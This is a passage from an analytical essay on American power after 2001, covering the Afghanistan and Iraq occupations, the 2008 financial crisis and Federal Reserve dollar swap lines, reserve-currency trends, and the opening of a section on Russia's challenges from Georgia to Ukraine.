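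By 21 November the talks had stalled over that stockpile (Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026). Iran's security chief refuses to send it abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*), and Iran has raised the prospect of enriching to 90 percent (Stephen's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*). On 6 December its mission in Vienna rejected a proposed 3 percent ceiling, arguing that the NPT contains no such limit (Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment*, 2026). The treaty sets no limit on enrichment levels, but it does require Iran to accept inspections.

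## The occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq

Neither Saddam Hussein nor the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan in 2001, had nuclear weapons or a great power willing to fight for them. The United States overthrew each within weeks, then spent years trying to set up governments that could survive without its troops. The Afghan government collapsed in August 2021, before the last American troops had left. Iraq's survived, but Iran has a great deal of influence over it.

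### Two quick victories

The Taliban were sheltering the al-Qaeda leaders behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and refused to hand them over. The United States began bombing on 7 October. A few hundred special forces soldiers and CIA officers worked with Afghan militias and called in air strikes. Within two months the Taliban had lost Kabul and then Kandahar, their last stronghold.

Iraq required a full invasion force, which reached Baghdad in three weeks. George W. Bush's main argument for the war was that Saddam was hiding chemical and biological weapons and working on a nuclear bomb. American inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

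In both countries the political aim grew after the invasion. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) traces this growth in Afghanistan. Congress created SIGAR, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, in 2008 to oversee reconstruction spending. The first goals were to break up al-Qaeda and keep terrorists from using the country as a haven. By April 2002 Bush was calling for something like the Marshall Plan, which had helped rebuild Europe after 1945. Officials reasoned that if the Afghan government provided security, courts, schools and electricity, Afghans would accept it as legitimate. The Taliban would then lose support, and al-Qaeda would have nowhere to return to. In Iraq, Bush hoped that a democracy would take root and set an example for the Middle East.

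| | Afghanistan | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion began | 7 October 2001 | 20 March 2003 |
| Capital fell | 13 November 2001 | 9 April 2003 |
| Peak US troops | about 100,000 (2010–11) | about 170,000 (2007) |
| US troops left | 30 August 2021 | December 2011, but returned in 2014 |
| US military deaths | about 2,450 | about 4,500 by the end of 2011 |
| Outcome | Taliban back in power | Elected government with close ties to Iran |

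### Counting the cost

Estimates of spending on the war in Afghanistan differ mostly because they count different things. SIGAR's total is $144.7 billion for reconstruction between 2002 and mid-2021, plus $763 billion for fighting. Nearly $90 billion of the reconstruction money went to the Afghan army and police. The A-Mark Foundation's *Afghanistan War* (2021) gives a much higher figure, $2.26 trillion, because it adds interest already paid on war debt, past care for veterans and related increases in the regular defence budget. It leaves out interest and veterans' care after 2021.

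The Congressional Research Service counted about $815 billion in appropriations for Iraq up to 2014, including reconstruction, embassy costs and veterans' health care. Researchers at Brown University's Costs of War project expect a total cost of $2.89 trillion by 2050, according to Army Times' *Wars in Iraq and Syria cost half a million lives, nearly $3T* (2023). That total also covers the later campaign in Syria and decades of future care for veterans.

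The Costs of War Project's *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026) puts the cost of all the wars that grew out of the 2001 attacks at more than $8 trillion, spent or committed through 2021. It estimates that violence in these wars had killed 905,000 to 940,000 people by 2023, nearly half of them civilians. The dead in Afghanistan included 66,000 Afghan troops and 48,000 civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *US-backed former Afghan government was ‘a white collar criminal enterprise’*.

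The project also estimates 3.6 to 3.8 million indirect deaths, from causes such as disease and malnutrition. That number is much less certain, because the project assumed four indirect deaths for every direct one. The estimate also covers Syria and Yemen, where other governments did much of the killing.

### Too few troops

A common guideline for pacifying a country is 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003, so it would have needed 500,000. The coalition had about 170,000 foreign troops in Iraq that summer, or roughly 7 per 1,000 inhabitants. Afghanistan had fewer than one per 1,000 in 2002. Before the invasion of Iraq, the army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that the occupation would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defence secretary, called the estimate "wildly off the mark".

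The guideline for troop numbers rests on weak evidence. James Quinlivan, the analyst who popularised it, had just 13 cases, according to the Dupuy Institute, a military research group. An army and marine field manual adopted the figure in 2006. The armed forces' joint manual dropped it in 2009, and by 2014 neither manual gave a benchmark for troop numbers, according to Small Wars Journal.

Larger studies give very different minimum troop levels. Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010), in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, examined 41 counterinsurgency campaigns for the Pentagon and supported a minimum of 20 troops per 1,000 residents. They estimated the chance of success at 50 percent with 16 troops per 1,000 and 75 percent with 40. But the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) describes an army analysis of 42 insurgencies that put the minimum at 2.8 per 1,000,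 with more troops needed as violence rises. Both studies used the same database.

| Standard | Troops per 1,000 people | Troops needed for Iraq in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Army analysis, minimum | 2.8 | 70,000 |
| Common guideline | 20 | 500,000 |
| Kneece and colleagues, high confidence | 40–50 | 1 million or more |

Much of the gap comes from definitions. Kneece and colleagues counted only the people living where the fighting took place, which raises the calculated troop density. They also called a campaign a success if the insurgents had not defeated the government's forces militarily, so a long stalemate counted as a success. Even so, they found three campaigns that failed with more than 50 troops per 1,000 residents, so a high troop density did not guarantee success.

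Baghdad was clearly short of troops in April 2003. Looters stripped most of the ministries while American soldiers looked on, because they had too few men and no orders to stop them. Many ammunition dumps were also unguarded, and insurgents later made roadside bombs from the shells stored there.

In May the American administrator of Iraq, Paul Bremer, barred senior members of Saddam's Baath Party from public jobs. A week later he dissolved the Iraqi army, which had nearly 400,000 men on its books. On paper, that army and the coalition together would have provided just over 20 troops per 1,000 Iraqis. Bremer argued that the conscripts had already gone home, and that Shia and Kurdish Iraqis would not have tolerated the return of an army that had repressed them. He was right that no intact army remained, but American officers had been planning to recall some units. The order left hundreds of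 thousands of men with military training unemployed and humiliated, and some joined the insurgency.

### Allies, neighbours and aid money

The occupiers also knew very little about the countries they were running. In late 2006 the American embassy in Baghdad had about 1,000 staff, six of whom spoke fluent Arabic. In Afghanistan, local strongmen exploited this ignorance. The British general Nick Carter, whom SIGAR quotes, said Gul Agha Sherzai, the governor of Kandahar, "made us flatten a whole load of people he wanted to get rid of". Sherzai said they were Taliban, and the coalition believed him. Some communities that suffered under men like him later supported the Taliban.

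The Americans often kept allies they knew to be abusive, because they had few troops of their own and had to rely on whoever could hold a district. Abdul Raziq, the police commander in Kandahar, was widely accused of torture and extrajudicial killing, but he kept order in a dangerous province. The Pentagon armed his men and paid their salaries until the Taliban assassinated him in 2018.

The insurgents could rest and recruit across borders that American ground forces mostly did not cross. Taliban leaders lived in Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons and controlled the main supply road to the American army in Afghanistan. Washington could threaten to cut off aid, but Pakistan could close the road, as it did for seven months from late 2011 after an American air strike killed 24 of its soldiers. In Iraq, foreign fighters came through Syria, and Iran armed Shia militias. The Pentagon later attributed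 603 American deaths in Iraq to Iran-backed groups.

Aid gave the Afghan government plenty of money but did not make it self-sufficient. In 2020 it received $8.6 billion in foreign grants, almost four times what it raised itself. According to SIGAR, American commanders were often judged by how much of their aid budget they spent, so they spent money faster than anyone could track it. Kabul Bank, which handled the salaries of soldiers and police, lent about $982 million to fictitious companies to benefit its politically connected shareholders. The main beneficiaries included a brother of the president and a brother of the vice president.

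Corruption also left the Afghan army smaller than its payroll showed. Officers listed nonexistent "ghost" soldiers and kept their wages. In the summer of 2021 President Joe Biden said Afghanistan had 300,000 troops and police. Khalid Payenda, a former acting finance minister, later guessed that the real number was at most 40,000 to 50,000. That is one man's estimate, but the official records were clearly wrong. On 14 August 2021, when the Taliban held most of the country, the records showed 93.5 percent of the police present for duty. Iraq had the same problem. In 2014 its prime minister announced that an inquiry had found 50,000 ghost soldiers.

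Afghan and Iraqi leaders had their own reasons to resist reform. In 2010 Afghan investigators arrested an aide to President Hamid Karzai after a wiretap recorded him asking for a bribe, and Karzai ordered his release within hours. The New York Times reported that the CIA was paying the aide. Washington had little leverage over Karzai because it could not credibly threaten to abandon a government whose collapse would be an American defeat.

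Imported institutions could go wrong even without theft, as Afghanistan's new courts did. The United States funded a formal, Western-style court system because traditional village justice often violated women's rights. But women who went to the new courts to escape violent husbands could be charged with sex outside marriage. Human Rights Watch estimated in 2013 that half of all women in Afghan prisons were there for "moral crimes".

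### Waiting for the Americans to leave

The Taliban could outlast the American army without defeating it, by surviving until American voters wanted the troops home. American presidents repeatedly announced roughly when the troops would leave. In December 2009 Barack Obama said in a single speech that he was sending 30,000 more troops and that withdrawals would begin in July 2011. He was trying to reassure the public and put pressure on the Afghan president, Hamid Karzai. The Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress set up to study the war, calls this kind of problem the "exit paradox".

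Donald Trump's first administration signed an agreement with the Taliban at Doha in February 2020, promising to withdraw American troops within 14 months. The Afghan government was not included in the talks. Biden went ahead with the withdrawal but delayed it by a few months. The American contractors who maintained the Afghan air force left with the troops.

The Taliban took the first provincial capital on 6 August 2021, without a fight according to one of the province's members of parliament. Nine days later, President Ashraf Ghani fled by helicopter and the Taliban entered Kabul. SIGAR found that the United States had built the Afghan forces as a copy of its own, dependent on skills and equipment they could not maintain alone. Once it was clear that the Americans were leaving, morale among the soldiers and police collapsed.

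The war in Afghanistan partly achieved its original aim. Al-Qaeda never again launched an attack on the scale of 2001 from there. But in July 2022 an American drone killed its leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in central Kabul, where he had been living under Taliban rule. The United States could still kill an enemy in Afghanistan, but it no longer had any say over who lived there.

### The surge in Iraq

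The best evidence that a better strategy could have worked comes from Iraq in 2007. By late 2006 Sunni insurgents and Shia militias were fighting a civil war around the American troops, and about 3,000 Iraqi civilians were dying each month. Bush sent about 30,000 more soldiers and put General David Petraeus in command. Petraeus moved troops from large bases to small posts in Baghdad's neighbourhoods, where they could protect residents, and put up concrete walls to keep out bombers and death squads.

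Violence stayed high for several months and then dropped quickly. American troop deaths in Iraq fell from 904 in 2007 to 314 in 2008, and civilian deaths fell by more than half.

Researchers still dispute how much of this the surge caused, because several other things happened at about the same time. Sunni tribes in Anbar province had begun turning against al-Qaeda in September 2006, before Bush announced the surge. The Americans later paid about 100,000 mostly Sunni fighters, many of them former insurgents, to guard their own districts. Muqtada al-Sadr, who led the largest Shia militia, declared a ceasefire in August 2007. Some researchers think the killing in Baghdad slowed mainly because the militias had already driven Sunni and Shia families out of each other's neighbourhoods.

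The political scientist Stephen Biddle and two colleagues compared local records of violence with accounts from American officers, and concluded in 2012 that neither the surge nor the Sunni revolt would have worked without the other. Earlier tribal revolts had failed because al-Qaeda murdered their leaders and too few American troops were nearby to protect them. Biddle was not a neutral observer, having advised Petraeus in Baghdad, but the comparison with the earlier revolts is persuasive. Their conclusion implies that 30,000 extra troops would probably have achieved much less in 2004, when few Sunni leaders wanted American help.

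Troop density is weak evidence here. Kneece and colleagues estimate that all the forces fighting the insurgency, including Iraqi ones, reached 20 per 1,000 inhabitants at the peak of the surge. Their model gives only slightly better than even odds of success at that level. Most of those forces were Iraqi, and many of the Iraqi police sympathised with the Shia militias.

Bush said the surge would give Iraqi leaders time to reconcile, but they mostly did not. Nouri al-Maliki, the Shia prime minister, gave permanent jobs to only some of the Sunni fighters whom the Americans had been paying. In the 2010 election his coalition finished two seats behind a rival with strong Sunni support, but he stayed in office with Iran's backing. The day after the last American troops left in December 2011, his government issued an arrest warrant for the Sunni vice president. In June 2014 Islamic State, which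 had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, captured Mosul from an army the United States had spent years training, and American forces returned to Iraq.

The deadline for American troops to leave Iraq came from an agreement that Bush had signed in 2008, and Iraqi leaders would not give the troops the legal immunity that Obama required for a longer stay. Defenders of the surge blame Obama for leaving too early, and a small remaining force might have noticed sooner how badly the Iraqi army was decaying. But even with about 50,000 troops in Iraq when Maliki secured his second term, the United States had little control over him.

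Iran had to do far less to gain influence. Several of the Shia parties that won power through elections had spent years in exile there, and the Iraqi state later put their militias on its payroll. The US Army's own history of the war, published in 2019, concluded that "an emboldened and expansionist Iran appears to be the only victor".

### Could a better plan have won?

On one reading of the two wars, military dominance does not turn into political control, because soldiers who can remove a government cannot make people obey the next one. On the other, these were wars of choice that the United States ran badly and could have won by making different decisions.

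SIGAR's work supports both views. For years its audits found specific, avoidable failures, and it identified between $26 billion and $29.2 billion in waste, fraud and abuse. But when it asked former senior officials for its last report whether the outcome had been inevitable, many thought the American goals might never have been achievable with any strategy. They were speaking after the collapse, however, when former officials could take comfort in believing that failure had been unavoidable. SIGAR closed on 31 January 2026, and the Modern War Institute at West Point has preserved its final report.

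The officials disagreed most about the turning points. Several blamed the exclusion of the Taliban from the 2001 conference in Bonn that set up the new Afghan government. Ronald Neumann, a former ambassador to Kabul, replied that the Taliban looked finished at the time and nobody could reasonably have known better. Douglas Lute, a former deputy national security adviser, said the best troops and surveillance drones always went to Iraq first. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network doubted that more attention would have helped, because the American presence already in Afghanistan was "not helpful".

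They also split over whether the United States should have stayed. Neumann thought it had simply run out of political will, and James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, favoured a slow drawdown over a generation. Carter Malkasian, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw very little evidence that Afghan forces would have succeeded even if the Americans had never announced a withdrawal. John Tierney, a former congressman, said success would have taken 900,000 to a million troops and outright colonisation. Afghanistan had about 40 million people by 2021, so it would have needed 800,000 security personnel under the common guideline, while the entire active US Army had fewer than 500,000 soldiers.

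Better planning could probably have made Iraq much safer. The country had oil revenue, an educated middle class and a working civil service, and Bremer and Washington made the worst early decisions themselves. Keeping part of the army and more of the officials might have prevented much of the killing. But even a calmer Iraq might not have done what Washington wanted, because it would still have had a Shia majority, and its elected leaders would have had good reasons to get along with Iran.

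The case that the war in Afghanistan was winnable is weaker. Over twenty years, four presidents tried small forces, large forces, counterinsurgency and negotiation, and the Afghan government never came close to covering its own costs. Leaving a few thousand troops there indefinitely might have kept the Taliban out of Kabul for longer. But the Taliban already held more territory before the withdrawal than at any time since 2001, so holding the cities would probably have required more American air strikes and led to many more Afghan deaths each year.

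Postwar Germany and Japan are the usual examples of successful occupations. Both had modern economies and experienced officials, both had formally surrendered, and neither had a neighbour sheltering an insurgency. The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) points out that the Americans were often trying to create institutions that Afghanistan had never had.

New evidence may change this assessment. The Afghanistan War Commission had interviewed 307 people by July 2026, and its *Interim Report 2026* (2026) describes newly released records on Obama's troop increase, the talks with the Taliban and Biden's withdrawal. The war with Iran has delayed the commission's meetings with Pakistani officials, who know the most about the Taliban's sanctuary. The final report is now due in August 2027.

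### How much the wars drained American power

The wars were expensive but took up a small share of the American economy. The most expensive year in Afghanistan was 2012, at $97.5 billion by the A-Mark Foundation's count, or about 0.6 percent of GDP. The Congressional Research Service calculated in 2010 that the two wars together had peaked at about 1.2 percent of GDP in 2008, compared with 2.3 percent for the Vietnam War in 1968 and 4.2 percent for the Korean War in 1952.

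Even by the broadest estimate of their cost, the United States could afford the wars, though it got very little for the money. The Costs of War project's estimate of $8 trillion is a little over 2 percent of American GDP from 2001 to 2021, which totaled roughly $340 trillion. Part of the $8 trillion will go to veterans in later decades, and the government borrowed most of what it spent, which spread the burden further.

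The occupations also wore out soldiers and equipment through repeated tours. For a decade the Pentagon bought mine-resistant trucks and surveillance drones to fight insurgents while China was building missiles and warships. It is hard to say how much more the United States would have done about China without the occupations, since few politicians of either party were asking for more in 2005.

The wars probably reduced Americans' willingness to use force more than their ability to pay for it. In August 2013 the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with nerve gas, a year after Obama had called chemical weapons a "red line". He prepared air strikes, but the British parliament, with Iraq in mind, voted against joining him. He then asked Congress for approval, found that he was likely to lose the vote, and accepted a Russian proposal for Syria to hand over its chemical weapons.

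## The 2008 financial crisis and the belief that American dominance was over

The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq took a small share of American output, but the financial crisis of 2008 damaged the economy that paid for them. The crisis began with American mortgages and banks, so it also hurt the country's reputation for economic competence. Most of the economic damage was temporary, but many people in Washington and foreign capitals concluded that American dominance was ending.

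### What the crisis did

American house prices began to fall in 2006, after lenders had spent years giving mortgages to people who could not afford them. Banks around the world owned securities built from those mortgages, and many had bought them with short-term loans. As losses mounted, nobody could tell which banks were sound, so lenders stopped renewing the loans. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and lending between banks almost stopped. Congress set aside $700 billion for a rescue. American output fell by about 4 percent between late 2007 and mid-2009, and unemployment reached 10 percent. China announced a $586 billion stimulus programme and kept growing at about 9 percent a year.

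American output had passed its pre-crisis peak by 2011, but the crisis did more lasting harm to American power through the federal budget. Debt held by the public rose from 39 percent of GDP in 2008 to about 70 percent in 2012, and in 2011 Congress responded by capping spending. By 2014 military spending was about a fifth below its 2010 peak after inflation, though part of that drop came from troops leaving Iraq. The United States still spent nearly three times as much on its military as China did.

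### What people concluded

Ten days after Lehman failed, Germany's finance minister, Peer Steinbrück, told his parliament that the United States would lose its status as the superpower of world finance.

The US National Intelligence Council made a broader forecast that November in *Global Trends 2025*. In its previous forecast, in 2004, it had expected American dominance to continue. This time it foresaw a "still-preeminent" United States sharing the top of a multipolar system with India and China (ODNI, 2008). It expected the country to have less freedom of action, even in military matters (Lobe, 2008), and the dollar to sink to "first among equals" among currencies (VOA News, 2008).

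The analysts made this forecast mostly by extrapolating years of fast growth in Asia, and the crisis was not their main reason for it. They had done most of their work before Lehman failed and finished it during the crisis, as Burrows and Harris (2009) recall in *Revisiting the Future*.

On 23 March 2009 the governor of China's central bank, Zhou Xiaochuan, called for a reserve currency "disconnected from individual nations". Reserves are the foreign money that central banks keep to pay for imports and defend their currencies, and most of it is in dollars. In *Reform the International Monetary System*, Zhou (2009) argued that a country whose currency the whole world holds cannot serve both its own economy and everyone else's. If it prints too little, the world runs short of reserves, and if it prints too much, the currency loses value. He wanted to build up the Special Drawing Right (SDR),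 a reserve asset that the IMF created in 1969 and values against a basket of major currencies. Russia had made a similar proposal the week before, according to Xinhua (2009).

This was a mild case of soft balancing, which means obstructing a stronger state through diplomacy, institutions and economic measures instead of arms. But China was also worried about its savings. It had nearly $2 trillion in reserves, probably most of it in dollars, and could not sell much without driving down the value of the rest. The IMF issued $250 billion worth of SDRs that August, but the dollar was the largest currency in the basket, and governments had to exchange SDRs for ordinary money before they could spend them.

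The richest countries also had to share management of the crisis with large developing economies. In November 2008 George W. Bush invited the leaders of the G20 to Washington. The group included both rich and developing economies, and its finance ministers had met since 1999. At Pittsburgh in September 2009, the leaders made the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation, in place of the much smaller G8. This gave China, India and Brazil a larger role in that cooperation, but they gained less power inside the IMF. Congress took five years to approve a 2010 agreement to give them more votes, and the United States kept enough votes to block major decisions.

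Public opinion changed more than the institutions did. From 2008, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people each year whether the top economic power was the United States, China, Japan or the European Union. Fox Business' *More Viewing China, Not the U.S., as World's No. 1 Economic Power* gives the figures for 2008 and 2012, and Pew's *Globally, More Name U.S. Than China as World’s Leading Economic Power* gives those for 2017.

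| Year | Countries surveyed | Named the United States | Named China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 14 | 45% | 22% |
| 2012 | The same 14 | 36% | 42% |
| 2017 | 38 | 42% | 32% |

China's economy in 2012 was only about half the size of America's at market exchange rates. The Chinese seem to have known this better than most: 48 percent of them named the United States as the world's top economy and 29 percent named their own country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More people see China as the world’s top economy, poll finds*. Americans were almost evenly split. The 2017 survey covered more countries, so its figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that many people were reacting to the latest economic news.

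Pew also asked about a more reasonable belief, that China would eventually replace the United States as the leading superpower. CNN Money (2013) reported that two-thirds of Chinese respondents believed this in 2013, up eight points from 2008, and that 47 percent of Americans agreed, up 11 points.

### How belief changes behaviour

A mistaken belief about power can still have effects, because governments act on what they expect others to do. Suppose a government values a disputed reef at 1 and expects to lose 2 if the US Navy intervenes. Seizing the reef is worth the risk only if the chance of intervention is below one in three. If the government's estimate of that chance falls from 50 percent to 25 percent, seizing the reef becomes worth the risk, even though neither navy's strength has changed.

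Allies make similar calculations. In August 2009 Yukio Hatoyama, about to become Japan's prime minister, wrote that the Iraq war and the financial crisis were ending the era of American-led globalism. He wanted closer ties with Asia, and he tried to move an American air base off Okinawa. But in May 2010 he gave up on moving the base, and he resigned the next month. That September a Chinese fishing boat rammed two Japanese coast guard vessels near islands that both countries claim, and Japan's next government turned back to the United States for reassurance.

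A belief in American decline can provoke reactions that make it less true. If it encourages China to push harder, China's neighbours have more reason to want American protection. It can also alarm Americans, and in 2011 Barack Obama announced that he would shift military and diplomatic attention towards Asia.

### Did China become more assertive?

Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in Joe Biden's White House, argued in *The Long Game* (2021) that the crisis changed Chinese strategy. He searched decades of Communist Party speeches, memoirs and official compilations for passages where leaders tied their strategy to their estimate of American power. After the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, China followed Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide its capabilities and bide its time. Doshi calls this period "blunting" because China quietly tried to weaken American leverage over it, for example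 by buying submarines, mines and missiles that could keep American ships away from its coast.

In July 2009 Hu Jintao, then China's leader, told a meeting of Chinese ambassadors that the balance of power had shifted. He added the word "actively" to Deng's instruction to "accomplish something." Doshi treats this speech as the start of a new phase of "building," when China worked to create its own order in Asia. China invested in aircraft carriers and other ships that can control distant waters. It later founded a development bank and lent heavily for roads and ports abroad.

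Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, thought that commentators had exaggerated the change in China's behaviour. In *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013), he examined seven episodes, mostly from 2010, that they had cited as proof. These included China's conduct at the Copenhagen climate talks, its anger over American arms sales to Taiwan and its response to North Korean attacks on the South. In most, he found that China had behaved much as before or had reacted to a new action by another country. He also found little evidence for a widely repeated story that Chinese officials had declared the South China Sea a "core interest", on a par with Taiwan. The main exception was maritime disputes, where he agreed that China had become tougher in some respects.

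Johnston has the better case for 2009 and 2010. Hu kept the advice to hide and bide, and adding one adverb to it is weak evidence of a new grand strategy. In December 2010 Dai Bingguo, China's senior foreign-policy official, published a long essay defending restraint. China had bought the hull of its first aircraft carrier in 1998, so it was at least considering carriers long before the crisis.

Later events fit Doshi's account better. China took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012, and from late 2013 it built about 3,200 acres of artificial land in the South China Sea, much of it for military bases. But Xi Jinping had become leader between these two events, and China's economy had nearly doubled in dollar terms between 2008 and 2012. A more ambitious leader with a much larger economy might have done the same things without the financial crisis. The crisis probably made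 Chinese leaders more confident, and perhaps brought forward a change that was already likely.

### The dollar swap lines

Most of the world's major central banks were borrowing dollars from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, while commentators were writing about the end of American financial power.

European banks had borrowed dollars for short periods to buy American mortgage securities and other dollar assets. When lenders refused to renew the loans, these banks needed dollars immediately. The European Central Bank (ECB) could create unlimited euros but no dollars. If European banks had all tried to buy dollars or sell their American assets at the same time, they would have made the panic worse on both sides of the Atlantic.

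A swap line solved this in three steps:

1. The Federal Reserve gave the ECB dollars and took euros of equal value at that day's exchange rate.
2. The ECB lent the dollars to banks in its own territory.
3. On an agreed date, from one day to about three months later, the ECB returned the dollars with interest and got its euros back at the original exchange rate.

The Federal Reserve therefore took no exchange-rate risk. It also had no contract with the commercial banks, so the foreign central bank bore the loss if a commercial bank failed to repay, as the Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines* explains.

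The Federal Reserve's first dollar swap lines, in December 2007, allowed up to $20 billion for the ECB and $4 billion for Switzerland. In October 2008 it removed the limits for the ECB, Switzerland, Britain and Japan. By the end of that month it had lines with 14 central banks. The last four to be added, those of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore, could each draw up to $30 billion. The amount outstanding peaked at nearly $600 billion in December 2008, according to Goldberg, Kennedy and Miu in *Central Bank Dollar Swap Lines*. *The Federal Reserve's dollar swap lines* reports that the swaps then made up almost a quarter of the Federal Reserve's assets.

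Nine central banks owed dollars at the end of 2008. Mosler Economics' *2008 swap line advances as a % of GDP* quotes the amounts from a Federal Reserve summary.

| Central bank | Dollars outstanding (billions) | Share of its economy's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| ECB | 291.4 | 2.4% |
| Japan | 122.7 | 2.5% |
| Britain | 33.1 | 1.1% |
| Switzerland | 25.2 | 5.1% |
| Sweden | 25.0 | 4.9% |
| Australia | 22.8 | 2.1% |
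| Denmark | 15.0 | 4.1% |
| South Korea | 10.4 | 1.1% |
| Norway | 8.2 | 1.7% |

The Federal Reserve's swap lines mattered even to South Korea, which had more than $200 billion in reserves but where investors were still pulling their money out. The South Korean stock market rose 12 percent the day after the Federal Reserve announced a line for the country.

American officials also refused swap lines to Iceland, whose banks had collapsed, and to India. The Federal Reserve chose large economies whose troubles could spread to the United States, and its need to prevent that limited what it could demand in return. It could refuse Iceland with little harm to the United States, but refusing the ECB would have wrecked American markets too. The swap lines gave the United States a position no other country had, though they would have been hard to use as a weapon against the largest borrowers.

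Bordo, Humpage and Schwartz describe fears in the United States that the swaps bypassed Congress's control over spending, since Congress had not voted to lend hundreds of billions of dollars abroad. Every borrower repaid in full. The lines expired in February 2010, but the Federal Reserve reopened five of them that May, when Greece's debts set off a new crisis in Europe, and made those five permanent in October 2013. In the 2020 pandemic, it again lent dollars faster and on a much larger scale than the IMF, according to Exante Data's *Fed swap lines during the 2020 global pandemic*.

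### Recovery or decline

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The System Worked* (2014) that global economic institutions had handled the crisis better than their reputation suggested. He compared it with the Great Depression of the 1930s, when governments raised tariffs and world trade shrank for years. After the 2008 crisis, trade fell about 12 percent in 2009 but grew about 14 percent in 2010. The G20 governments mostly kept their markets open, tripled the IMF's lending resources and agreed on stricter rules for bank capital. China had the most obvious opportunity to undermine the system, but it stimulated its own economy and contributed money to the IMF. Drezner argued that governments cooperated partly because the United States was still powerful enough to lead, and partly because China had gained too much from the system to want to break it.

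The Depression is a low standard for comparison, and unemployment in southern Europe stayed very high for years. Drezner fairly attributes much of that to European policy. His argument has more trouble with the fact that the most important rescue did not come from a global institution. Eric Helleiner argued in *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014) that the G20 mattered less than people thought and that the Federal Reserve acted largely alone. If he is right, the crisis is weaker evidence for global governance and stronger evidence that the world depended on Washington.

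Christopher Layne, another political scientist, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *This Time It's Real* (2012). Earlier predictions of American decline, including those of the 1980s, had failed, but Layne thought they were premature rather than wrong. He attributed the decline to American debt and the rise of new great powers, above all China, which was moving the centre of economic power to Asia. He expected deficits to force deep cuts in military commitments within about a decade, and he doubted that foreigners would keep lending so cheaply to a country that might let its currency lose value. Without the dollar's special role, he argued, the United States could not afford its position.

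Drezner and Layne could both be right, because a country can be the only one able to stop a banking panic while its share of world power is shrinking. Layne's argument about China has held up well, but his argument about money has done much worse so far. Investors bought dollars during the crisis, even though it had started in the United States, and the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds fell below 2 percent in 2012. Debt held by the public has since reached about 100 percent of GDP, and foreigners still lend. They charge higher rates than in 2012, so Layne's fiscal warning could yet come true, but the forced retreat he expected within a decade did not happen.

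### The record since 2008

World output was about $118 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The American share was higher than in 2008.

| | 2008 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| American share of world output | 23% | 26% (2025) |
| Chinese share of world output | 7% | 16.5% (2025) |
| Dollar's share of reserves | 64% | 56.7% (mid-2026) |

Part of the American increase reflects exchange rates, because the dollar was unusually weak in 2008. But the United States did not collapse as an economic power, and China's gains came mostly at the expense of Europe's and Japan's shares. The comparison is much less favorable to the United States after adjusting for price differences. At purchasing power parity (PPP), China's economy overtook America's in 2013, according to the World Bank's *Tracking GDP in PPP terms shows rapid rise of China and India*.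 StatisticsTimes (2026), using IMF projections, puts China's share of world GDP at PPP in 2026 at 19.8 percent and the United States' at 14.5 percent.

The dollar's share of reserves has fallen by about seven percentage points in more than seventeen years, based on the 2008 figure in Reuters' *Global reserves fall for second straight quarter* (2009) and the latest in EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). The true fall is probably a little smaller. The 2008 data covered only about two-thirds of the world's reserves, and the IMF has since filled the gaps with estimates. These slightly lower the dollar's share for the years before 2018 and slightly raise it afterwards, according to Kwende and Nephew's *Improving the Analytical Usefulness of the IMF’s COFER Data* (2025).

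No single currency has replaced the dollar. In mid-2025 the euro accounted for about 20 percent of reserves and the Chinese yuan for about 2 percent. Many central banks have also bought gold, which the IMF leaves out of these figures. Western governments gave some of them a new reason to buy it when they froze Russia's reserves in 2022. In a 2026 survey by the World Gold Council, an industry body, 74 percent of the central banks that responded expected the dollar's share to be lower in five years.

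Brad Setser and Alex Etra think people pay too much attention to this number. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), they point out that the world's stock of dollar reserves has hardly changed in ten years, while state-owned banks and pension funds have built up large dollar holdings that do not count as reserves. China's state banks now hold almost as much in foreign assets as its central bank. Seventeen years after Zhou's essay, a good part of China's foreign savings is still in dollars.

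## Russia's challenges from Georgia to Ukraine

In August 2008, five weeks before Lehman Brothers failed, Russia fought a five-day war against Georgia, a small neighbour whose army the United States had been training. It annexed Crimea in 2014 and tried to take control of all of Ukraine in 2022, when its economy was about a thirteenth the size of America's at market exchange rates. Russia has held Crimea for more than twelve years, whereas Iraq lost Kuwait within months of annexing it.

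### Munich and Bucharest

Vladimir Putin set out his objections to American power in Munich on 10 February 2007. His *Speech and the Following Discussion at the Munich Conference on Security Policy* (Putin, 2007) defined a unipolar world as one with "one center of authority, one center of force, one center of decision-making". That is closer to Bostrom's singleton than to what political scientists mean by unipolar. Putin thought such a world impossible because no country had the resources to run it, but he accused the United States of trying. He also called NATO's expansion a "serious provocation".

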